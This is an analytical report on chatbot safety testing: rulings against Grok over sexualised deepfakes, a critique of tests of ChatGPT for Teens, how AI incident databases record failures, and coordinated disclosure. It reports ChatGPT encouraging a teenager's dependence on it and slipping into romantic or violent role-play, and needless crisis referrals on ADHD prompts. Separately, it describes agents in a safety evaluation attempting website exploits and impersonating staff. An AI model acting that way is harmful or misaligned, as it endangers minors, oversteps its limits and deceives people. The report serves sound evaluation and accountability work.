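Canada's privacy commissioner ruled on 11 June that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information to create sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The report cites the counts by CCDH and AI Forensics. The commissioner took no position on the exact number of images, but concluded that they were present based on the public data and the companies' failure to deny it. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to estimate the number of harmful images made through its standalone service, which was also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

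The companies argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate and said they were taking all reasonable steps. The commissioner acknowledged that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown the safeguards worked. Placing the burden of proof on the companies was sensible, since xAI, unlike Reuters' reporters, can run thousands of prompts on every Grok interface. But the commissioner could only recommend changes. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reported that the recommendations included suspending Grok on X until a comprehensive safeguard was in place, and that the companies rejected the findings. They committed to some other privacy measures. In a statement on the case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for powers to fine companies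 and order them to comply.

Ofcom ran its own tests. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. By 14 October, it had not decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some pornography on X had been accessible to accounts without a verified adult age, and that X fixed this immediately when told. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, noting that the age-check problem was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation.

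The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either, more than ten months after opening its case. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual reports X has published on the risks of its service assessed Grok. She argues that the EU should enforce the rules it already had before relying on new ones. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the week of 3 December. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI by early February, and California's had ordered X and Grok to stop generating explicit images without consent. Three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued in March.

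None of this establishes whether Grok still makes the images. Offlimits' video of 9 March appears to be the latest outside test with a published result, and nobody seems to have repeated Reuters' prompts since January. Readers can also mistake old results for new ones. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok, then cited Reuters' finding that Grok was "still generating" sexualised images without giving the finding's date, which was more than eight months earlier. A new test on all three surfaces could be small. If 60 independent prompts on a surface produced no sexualised images, the rate there for that kind of request would probably be below 5%.

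## ChatGPT for Teens: the same prompts before and after a safety launch

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections for users aged 13 to 17. The day before, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had finished testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. Its Youth AI Safety Institute then ran the same prompts on the new version. Reuters may not have taken this step in its test of Grok.

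The institute's results, published on 7 October, were mixed. In a crisis, ChatGPT named a hotline less often than before but encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult more often. The institute also reported that, on new accounts, ChatGPT had sent parents no alerts after explicit conversations about suicide. OpenAI disputes that finding, and its objection is partly justified.

### How the test worked

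OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, homework help that steers teenagers away from ready-made answers, and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI turns on a collection of settings, hidden instructions, filters and interface features for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, rather than using a separate model.

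The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The prompts covered mental health, homework, role-play and the teenager's relationship with the chatbot. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed the 390 mental health prompts in advance and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. The testers entered these prompts through accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. They recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the user to a specific kind of professional, pointed to general medical help, or encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult.

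Deciding in advance which prompts need a referral is a strength because it leaves less room for a tester's expectations to affect the count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers instead judged ChatGPT's answers after reading them.

### Fewer hotlines, but nearly as many referrals

The first five rows of the table cover all 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The remaining rows give the hotline rate for particular conditions.

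| Share of replies | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to general medical help | 46% | 37% |
| Gave any of these three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Hotline: depression | 63% | 3% |
| Hotline: psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Hotline: suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
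| Hotline: eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Hotline: substance use | 4% | 58% |

The hotline rate fell by 10 points, or about 20 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 even if no prompt drew a hotline in both rounds. Many did, because the rates for suicide and self-harm are too high for the two sets not to overlap, so the true p-value is lower. The number of replies with any resource fell by only about six, which could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because some of the prompts belonged to longer scripted conversations.

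Each of the three kinds of resource became 9 or 10 percentage points less common, but the share of replies with at least one fell by only 3 points. The main change was that ChatGPT named fewer kinds in each reply. The three rates add up to an average of 1.47 kinds per reply before the launch and 1.18 after. Replies had also become about half as long, which left less room for a list. A frightened 13-year-old may do better with one clear instruction than with three, but it matters which one ChatGPT keeps, because a hotline will usually answer at night, when a doctor's office is closed.

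The institute warns in its summary that after the launch ChatGPT "missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals". This is correct, since 26% of the replies gave no resource, but a reader could easily blame the launch for the whole problem. Most of it was already there in July, before the launch, when 23% of the replies gave no resource (about 46 prompts, compared with 52 afterwards).

The results for suicide and self-harm show the same pattern. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, but the share that gave any resource stayed at 88%. After the launch, ChatGPT referred some users to a professional or medical care without naming a hotline. About one reply in eight gave no resource either before or after the launch, which seems more worrying than the fall in hotline referrals.

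Depression had the steepest fall, from 63% to 3%. How bad this is depends on the prompts, because a teenager with depression who is not in immediate danger may need a therapist more than a crisis line. The institute recommends that ChatGPT name a hotline whenever a prompt about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or psychosis warrants a resource, but it doesn't list depression. Still, its psychiatrists had decided that the depression prompts called for some kind of help.

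A chatbot can also refer teenagers to crisis resources too often. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A chatbot that attached a hotline number to every message would get a perfect score for referrals, but teenagers would soon stop reading the number.

Other changes in the crisis replies are harder to justify by their shorter length. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. The share of replies with urgent phrases, such as advice to call emergency services immediately, also fell from 88% to 78%. A counsellor needs to know whether someone has already hurt themselves before deciding what to suggest, and a chatbot that doesn't ask has to reply without that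 information.

The shorter replies were also harder to read. On matched prompts, the average rose from about an eighth-grade to about a tenth-grade reading level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. The scale uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so a word like "pediatrician" raises the score even though most 13-year-olds know it. But the institute also found that replies meant to send them to hospital used clinical terms few of them would know.

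### Whether the launch caused the changes

A before-and-after comparison can show that ChatGPT's responses changed, but it can't separate the effect of the launch from that of other changes in the same weeks. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model. Its report also describes a conversation about psychosis in which ChatGPT interrupted the tester to ask for feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT" and offered two replies to choose from, so OpenAI was evidently trying out different versions on at least one of the accounts.

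A comparison group would have helped. If the testers had also put the prompts to adult accounts in both periods, they could have estimated the effect of the teen features as

(T₂ − T₁) − (A₂ − A₁)

where T is the hotline rate on teen accounts, A is the rate on adult accounts, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose the rate on adult accounts had fallen from 30% to 20% over the same weeks (invented figures). The estimate would then be zero, and an update to the shared model would be the likely cause. The institute did test accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and for a different purpose.

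The fall from 63% to 3% for depression and the rise from 4% to 58% for substance use are weak evidence of new instructions for particular subjects rather than gradual drift in the model. The instructions could have come with the teen features, but OpenAI could also have changed them for everyone.

The results may also differ because the testers used different accounts. They ran 990 prompts on a linked 13-year-old's account before the launch and 450 on a separate one afterwards. Both had ChatGPT's memory turned on, so earlier conversations on each account may have influenced its later replies.

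None of this matters much to a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT, because the September replies are the ones the child would have received. But it means the tests don't support the institute's claim that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode", only the weaker claim that some were worse after the launch than before it.

All the results come from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so teenagers elsewhere may get different hotlines or a different version of the product. The institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. This matters less for hotlines, since a reply either names one or doesn't, than for judgements about tone.

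### What held up and what stayed the same

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It also generally refused to give self-harm methods or restrictive diets, or to help a teenager hide self-harm. Clinicians who reviewed the crisis replies found much of the content sound, and some of it better than in July. When ChatGPT did name a hotline, the details were current. In 2025, RAND's researchers had found it giving out an old number.

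These are substantial successes. They concern the failures that earlier testers had found most alarming, and a parent who read only the "Unacceptable Risk" rating would not learn of them. The refusals were less reliable in borderline cases. ChatGPT would decline to kiss a user, but if the tester started talking to it as a jealous partner would, it answered as the tester's boyfriend or girlfriend. It also said twice that it would limit a violent role-play and then narrated the scene in the first person, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit even when the scene is not graphic.

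The clearest broken promise was about friendship. The institute ran 168 prompts about the user's development and relationships on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. Most replies were functionally identical, and some were almost the same word for word. ChatGPT still claimed to have a favourite colour. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it still replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

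This result is more secure than the fall in hotline mentions. OpenAI had promised a change and the testers found almost none, which a model update could explain only if it happened to cancel out the effect of the new protections. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. His description fits the replies to the friendship prompts but not the crisis replies, which had become shorter and less urgent and contained almost no questions.

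The institute is probably too strict about some of the language, though. It counts phrases such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting" as implying that ChatGPT has feelings. OpenAI could remove them, but a reply to a suicidal teenager might then sound impersonal. The institute has a stronger case against the chatbot telling a lonely teenager that it enjoys their company, which OpenAI's own rules forbid.

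The results were most lopsided for homework. With the tutoring feature off, ChatGPT often suggested turning it on but still completed all 80 of the testers' assignments, up from about 80% before the launch. Teenagers could also leave the tutoring hours their parents had set by deleting a tag from the message. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that it had intended this, after consulting teenagers and education experts. Although the two sides agree about what the product does, they disagree about whether parents would expect a schedule they set to be optional.

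### The alerts that did not arrive

A parent who links an account to their child's can receive an alert if OpenAI thinks the child may be in serious danger. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explained that software first detects a worrying prompt, and a small team of trained reviewers then looks for signs of acute distress before an alert about self-harm is sent.

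To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. It used four test personas aged 13 to 17, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder within the first few exchanges and kept returning to the subject. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour. OpenAI's target is to send an alert within an hour, but none of the accounts triggered one at all.

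The main crisis tests ran for weeks on paid accounts and produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the relevant subject. These alerts can't be turned into a useful rate per prompt, because hundreds of prompts on these accounts warranted a crisis resource, but OpenAI may never have meant to send a parent hundreds of messages.

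The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a disclosure is. It then let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings. OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can reach a parent. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It published this in a note and said it stood by its interpretation.

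OpenAI went further in public, telling the Associated Press that the findings were inaccurate because "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This is a strong objection to the alert test, but it doesn't answer most of the other findings, because a delay in activating alerts can't explain why ChatGPT left out a hotline or offered to be a teenager's friend.

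### What the alert finding still supports

Only the accounts linked for at least three hours can provide evidence of whether alerts work once they are active, and the institute did not say how many there were. If there were three, the lack of alerts would be compatible with a system that alerts parents up to 63% of the time. If there were ten, the limit would be 26%. It is also unclear how much of each conversation took place more than three hours after linking. The test therefore shows that alerts can miss an explicit disclosure, but not that they usually do.

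In one case, not sending an alert may have been correct. The persona with suicidal thoughts had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father, and she told ChatGPT that she feared what he would do if it contacted him. A trained reviewer might reasonably have decided against alerting him because a message could have made things worse for her. The institute still counted every account without an alert as a failure.

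The theory about account history has weaker support than the institute suggests. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new ones, but they were also paid accounts, and their links had presumably been active for longer. Any of these differences could explain the result. The dates also raise doubts, because testing after the launch began on 25 August and the alert about suicide and self-harm came on 28 August. Unless the testers had used that account earlier, it had about three days of history rather than weeks.

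The other alert after the launch, about disordered eating, came on 11 September. OpenAI had turned on that kind of alert only the day before, more than three weeks after announcing it, so the account's history could hardly have produced one sooner. On the new accounts, too, an eating disorder conversation that ended before 10 September could not have triggered an alert, however long the accounts had been linked. One example in the report, from a free account linked to a parent, is from 17 September, so at least some of the testing on new accounts probably took place after the alerts were turned on.

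The institute also suggests that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework may be no better protected than one with a new account. This could be true, but the institute did not test such an account. Researchers could do so by linking 20 accounts for a week, filling half with conversations about distress and half with homework, and then making the same disclosure on each. If eight of the ten distress accounts produced an alert but only two of the ten homework accounts did, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02).

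The institute could have fixed this more simply before publication by creating another dozen accounts, leaving them linked for a day, and running the same personas again. That would have delayed the report by a few days but removed OpenAI's best objection. Showing the company a draft was still worthwhile, because readers would not otherwise have known about the three-hour delay.

Parents had no obvious way to know about the wait either. At the start of August, OpenAI's help page said that changes to settings might not take effect right away, but it did not mention a wait for alerts. By 28 October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* stated that the wait could last "up to a few hours" after linking. A parent who links accounts because a child seems to be in trouble that evening is relying on alerts during those hours. The dispute weakened the original finding, but it also exposed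 a gap in the protection.

The alerts have two other weaknesses that don't depend on the three hours. The ones the testers received did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current. Parents also get no alerts unless they and their child have linked their accounts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the new tests, warned that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

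### OpenAI's figures on hotlines and age

OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to under-18s during the period of the tests. This could be true despite the fall from 33% to 23%, because the two findings may measure different things. If OpenAI counted every hotline it displayed, the total could have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT or raised a crisis, even if each reply became less likely to include one. OpenAI may also have counted banners that appear outside the reply. Fried's article gives no figures from OpenAI, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI could largely resolve the question by publishing the weekly share of flagged conversations that displayed a hotline from July to September.

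The institute also tested OpenAI's age-prediction system. Over seven days, testers ran about 1,000 prompts on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and puberty and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen version. OpenAI had a better answer to this test. According to Fried, the company says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately draws on several signals, with some extra protection in the meantime. A seven-day test can't refute that claim, but it does show that a 13-year-old with a false birthday can spend at least a week outside the teen version.

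Fried quotes OpenAI as welcoming independent evaluation but saying these tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI is one of the companies that fund Common Sense Media. This funding doesn't seem to have softened the report, which calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

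### Comparison with the 2025 assessments

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Less than a month later, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, while acknowledging that its safeguards had improved. In November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for mental health support "Unacceptable". The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people, according to the press release from Common Sense Media (2025), which had worked with a Stanford mental health laboratory.

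The companies' replies were much like those of 2026. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests took place before it introduced important updates. OpenAI said the assessment did not reflect its safeguards, including "industry-leading parental notifications for acute distress", as Dataconomy reported. A year later, those notifications were the feature with the most disputed results. BrightCanary has also reported getting no alerts from a linked account, but it sells parental monitoring and has a commercial interest in that result.

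The institute changed its assessment between rating ChatGPT "High Risk" and rating it "Unacceptable Risk" in 2026, so the new rating doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous. The 2026 rating combines two previously separate assessments, one of which was already "Unacceptable", and the institute has added tests of severe harms and longer conversations. It says the two years' results are not a direct measure of change. The rating also doesn't show the effect of the August launch. For its most severe categories of harm, the institute requires a referral in 95% of warranted cases, and ChatGPT fell short of that standard both before and after the launch. Only the matched prompts allow a comparison, and they go back no further than July.

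OpenAI has continued to change the alerts since October. By 22 November, it had added notifications for parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends a teenager's account, over a serious concern about violence. It was introducing them gradually, so two linked accounts could behave differently on the same day. On 30 November, OpenAI still said that its alerts were not real-time monitoring and might not identify every concern. That description is consistent with nearly everything the institute observed, but many parents would expect a good deal more from a safety alert.

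## What incident databases record about repeated failures

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository collect reports of AI failures from around the world. Readers can use them to find out what someone reported and when, but can seldom learn from an entry whether the failure still occurs. For example, OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's alerts to parents in the autumn of 2026, so anyone who wants to know whether an old complaint about the alerts still holds has to compare news stories with help pages.

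### How a report becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and belongs to a US nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. In mid-November 2026 its home page featured incident 1828. The number of incidents in the database is probably a little lower, because editors sometimes merge duplicate entries.

Suppose Ben's newspaper publishes his story about Ana and the cleaning products, and a reader submits it to the AI Incident Database. The reader fills in a form with the article's address, title, author, date and full text, and marks it as an incident or an issue. Following *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then checks whether a specific event took place, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether the harm would probably have happened without that system, whether anyone suffered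 or nearly suffered harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

If Ana mixed the products and fell ill, that is an incident. If a neighbour stopped her as she was about to pour, it is still an incident, because the guide counts near harm when something outside the system prevented the injury. If she only noticed the mistake and posted her screenshot, the guide would usually treat it as an issue or a product error, since nobody relied on the answer.

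The editor also searches for an existing entry. If a second newspaper writes about Ana, the editor adds its article as another report under the same incident, and would do the same for a later lawsuit or apology. For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. The database records allegations without establishing whether they are true.

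The categories come from McGregor, Paeth and Lam's *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), which defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They added the issue category because reports without a known victim had piled up in the queue. For instance, at least nine reports described Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before listing an incident.

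A variant is an incident that involves the same system as one already listed and has similar causes and harms. If the chatbot gave a second person the same answer it gave Ana, and that person also fell ill, that would be a variant. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because a single language model can produce thousands of similar incidents, far more than editors could write up separately. They proposed numbering variants after a decimal point, so that AIID:1040.2 would be a variant of Incident 1040. Anyone can suggest a variant through a box on the incident's page, even if no newspaper has covered it.

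### What the Tessa and Meta entries contain

The database lists Tessa's diet advice as Incident 545, with 46 reports, including Vice's article and The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). The Vice article covers the charity's denial, Alexis Conason's replication and the bot's withdrawal. Readers can learn much of the story, but only from the articles, because the database has no field for replication that software could search.

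Schwartz and Lam (2023), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's newsletter, described Tessa as an issue that became an incident. Vice had first reported the plan to replace the helpline's staff with a chatbot, and days later reported the harmful answers. This is the order in which the press found out, but Monika Ostroff had complained about Tessa's dieting advice in October 2022, seven months before Vice's reports, so the supposed risk had probably already become a harm.

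Ostroff's complaint also shows that variants can be hard to identify. Tessa's operator attributed the complaint to a different part of the bot from the one behind the later failures. If that is right, the guide would favour linking the two as related incidents. The bot's designers disputed the operator's account, and if it was wrong, the later episode could be a variant.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040* lists a partial fix: Meta adjusted some safeguards after the Wall Street Journal's tests but reportedly still allowed some role-play involving underage personas. According to an editor's note, testing began in January 2025, and the incident date, 26 April, is the day the newspaper published. Using that date as the start of the failure would therefore place it months too late.

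The rest of the history is missing or hard to find. The entry has two reports, one by The Wall Street Journal and one by Reuters from August 2025. Meta's objection that the tests were "manufactured" appears only in the text of the Journal's article. The entry doesn't include 404 Media's check that Meta had blocked teenage accounts from AI Studio, and it lists Meta's products without their versions.

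The database has a separate record for a company's response, though the Meta entry shows none. Under the guide, a response must be a concrete action, such as disabling a feature or updating a model. Meta's separate chatbot for teenagers would qualify, but Meta's criticism of the testers would not. An early example from the AI Incident Database covers Facebook's removal of 610 accounts and dozens of pages linked to a manipulation campaign. The editors noted that Facebook had not explained how it would prevent a recurrence. This is useful to record, but it concerns what the company promised, and only a re-test could show whether the action worked.

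### Is a staged conversation an incident?

In August 2025, Common Sense Media reported that Meta AI had given dangerous answers about suicide and eating disorders to testers using teenage accounts. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 1200*, although according to the editor's note the evidence comes from structured testing "rather than confirmed harm to an identified user". The note explains that the case was included because the chatbot was a live product open to adolescents, and it describes the answers as alleged near-harm events.

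That is hard to reconcile with the guide the database published in October 2026. Under the guide, near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone until an outside factor stopped it. The teenagers in these conversations did not exist, so nobody was in danger and there was no harm for an outside factor to prevent. The guide also normally excludes errors confined to testing, and says that a harmful response from a chatbot is not automatically an incident.

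"Issue" would have been the better label, because a probable harm that nobody has detected is very close to the database's definition of an issue. The best argument for the editor's choice is that real teenagers were using the same chatbot and some had probably received similar answers. This is plausible, and the guide lets editors depart from its rules.

The case for Incident 1040 is stronger, even though it also rests on staged tests. Meta's own 0.02% figure for sexual responses to under-18s suggests that real minors were affected, and the entry would be more convincing if it included that figure.

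A test can also cause an incident directly. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety evaluation run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff (Incident 1828). This is quite different from a reporter talking to a chatbot as an invented child, because the evaluation affected real people, not all of whom had agreed to take part.

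Because of the label, a researcher counting incidents in which chatbots endangered teenagers would include Incident 1200, and might then describe the total as the number of teenagers harmed.

### The same failure in a new model

The Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful answers from both GPT-4o and its replacement, GPT-5. Whether the second result counts as a variant depends partly on what "the same system" means. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its interface and the people operating it, so ChatGPT might remain one system when OpenAI changes the model inside it. But they warn researchers not to assume that a product is technically identical after several years under one name. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the causes are similar, since two models may fail on the same question for different reasons.

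A variant must also be an incident in its own right, and a re-test with an invented user usually harms nobody. An editor could instead attach the test to the original incident as another report, or file it as an issue. If the new model harmed a real person, a new incident linked to the old one would be more useful than a variant, because it would show that the failure had persisted in a later release. The guide allows a separate incident when grouping events would hide something of historical significance.

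A re-test that finds the failure gone is even harder to classify. It describes no harm, so it is neither an incident nor a variant, and it barely qualifies as an issue. An editor can attach an article about the re-test as a further report or mention it in a note, but such notes are optional. The database therefore tends to record failures but not the repairs that followed, so a company that fixed its chatbot in a week can look much the same as one that did nothing.

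### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that, according to the AI Incident Database, automatically collects and classifies news reports in real time. This automation makes the monitor much larger than the AI Incident Database. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, and about 18,100 on a page whose latest entry was from 4 October. A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident, which is close to what the AI Incident Database calls an issue.

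Independent researchers developed the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which covers controversies as well as harms and is not limited to AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AIAAIC's submission form with those of 11 other reporting systems, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD reporting framework. Sean McGregor co-wrote both *FLARE-AI* and the AI Incident Database's guide.

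| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies entries | Anyone, even anonymously; editors decide | Software that collects news articles | People who use a public form, but not anonymously |
| What it covers | Incidents, with issues as a separate type | Incidents and hazards | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| Size | Numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 | About 18,100, early October 2026 | Not given in the survey |
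| Where a fix might appear | Description, attached reports, responses or an optional note | Summary written by AI | Not covered by the survey |

The OECD's reporting framework is separate from its monitor. Longpre and colleagues found that the framework covers 21 of the 29 kinds of information they looked for, while the forms of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC each cover 9. But the OECD had not opened the framework to public submissions. Some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

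An entry in the monitor can mention a company's reaction. The summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), which is labelled as AI-generated, notes that Meta removed several of the chatbots after press coverage. This doesn't show that Meta solved the problem, because removing some chatbots doesn't prevent users from creating similar ones, and the summary doesn't mention anyone checking whether they did.

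### Why the number of entries is not a rate of harm

An event enters one of these databases only if someone notices it, usually a journalist, and if an editor or a program then picks it up. The expected number of entries about a chatbot is therefore roughly

conversations × harms per conversation × share of harms that become public × share of those that the database adds

Suppose that chatbot A has a billion conversations and causes one harm per million conversations, or 1,000 harms. If 1% of them become public and the database adds them all, A has 10 entries. Chatbot B has 50 million conversations and causes 10 harms per million, or 500 harms, but it attracts less press attention, so only 0.4% become public and B has two entries. B causes harm ten times as often per conversation as A but has a fifth as many entries.

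The number of reports attached to an incident is no better a measure. The entry for Tessa, which had about 2,500 users, has 46 reports, while Incident 1040, which involves Meta's apps and their roughly three billion users, has two. The difference mostly reflects how many articles people wrote and submitted.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents a database records. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. The search was worthwhile because few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have seen those cases. But Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurred.

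The same batch contained 11 incidents in a group covering chatbots and risks of self-harm or violence. At least eight are dated 2024 or 2025. A plot of incidents by the date they were added to the database would show a cluster of chatbot harms in the summer of 2026, even though most of the events were at least ten months old by then.

The database as a whole is also growing faster. It added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and its numbering then advanced by 210 between the start of August and mid-November. AI may well be causing more harm, since more people use it for more things, but better searching or more time for editing could also explain the rise.

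Neither better classification nor a different denominator solves this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's reports so that policymakers can follow trends. Its pilot study sensibly checked the labels by comparing eight models with expert reviewers, but even perfect labels wouldn't reveal harms that nobody reported. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for the growth in AI coverage, but calculating a harm rate would require dividing by the amount of AI use.

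### What a re-tester would need

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a developer interface and other companies' products. Yet most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A tester trying to repeat a failure needs all these details too, along with a record of earlier attempts.

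| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 without changing its name |
| Product surface and type of account | Meta's 2025 fix applied to accounts registered to teenagers |
| Number of tries, number of harmful answers and the rule for judging them | Reuters' counts for Grok let readers judge whether the fall between its two rounds could be chance |
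| Date of the latest successful replication | For Grok, this appears to be Offlimits' video of 9 March 2026 |
| Date of the latest clean test, with the number of tries | One clean try is much weaker evidence of a fix than sixty |

None of the 12 systems appears to collect all of this. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures, probably comes closest. According to Longpre and colleagues, it records the affected models and scores flaws partly on how reproducible they are. The US cybersecurity agency CISA supports the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, a format for software flaws that includes a status such as "investigating" or "remediated". FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, can produce reports for both.

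The status "remediated", borrowed from software, would need some changes to suit chatbots. A software company can often point to the line of code that caused a flaw and the version that removed it, but a chatbot's failure may become rarer without disappearing, or return when the company changes the model. An entry marked "remediated" would soon mislead people unless it also included the date of the last test, the number of tries and the tester's name.

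## Telling the developer first: coordinated disclosure for chatbot flaws

The editors of an incident database usually learn of a failure from a published story. A tester can tell the developer before publishing and allow it some time to act, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. Security researchers have worked this way for about 30 years. Chatbot testers can use many of their methods, but a harmful answer differs from a security flaw in ways that complicate every step.

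### How it works for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher called Carla finds that a web server program lets strangers read private files.

1. **Private report.** Carla tells the program's maker which version she tested and exactly what she did.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker's engineers repeat her steps and get the same result.
3. **Time to fix.** The engineers write a patch while Carla keeps quiet until an agreed date, often 90 days away.
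4. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch, Carla publishes her findings, and the flaw gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

Other people can use a flaw's CVE number to protect themselves. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who finds that a server runs version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server. A simple lookup shows that this version has the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and that the owner should install a newer version. If the maker ignores the person who reports a flaw, that person can publish it anyway, which gives the maker a good reason to answer.

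### Why chatbots fit it badly

The first difficulty is confirming the flaw. Carla's steps work every time, but a company that tries a reported prompt a few times may see no failure, just as Ben might. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Five, including Meta, gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some kinds of AI flaw. Meta's policy mentions problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". For one type of attack on AI agents, OpenAI (2026) pays only if the attack works at least half the time. Such a threshold would exclude a self-harm failure that occurs in 5% of conversations, even if thousands of people encountered it every day.

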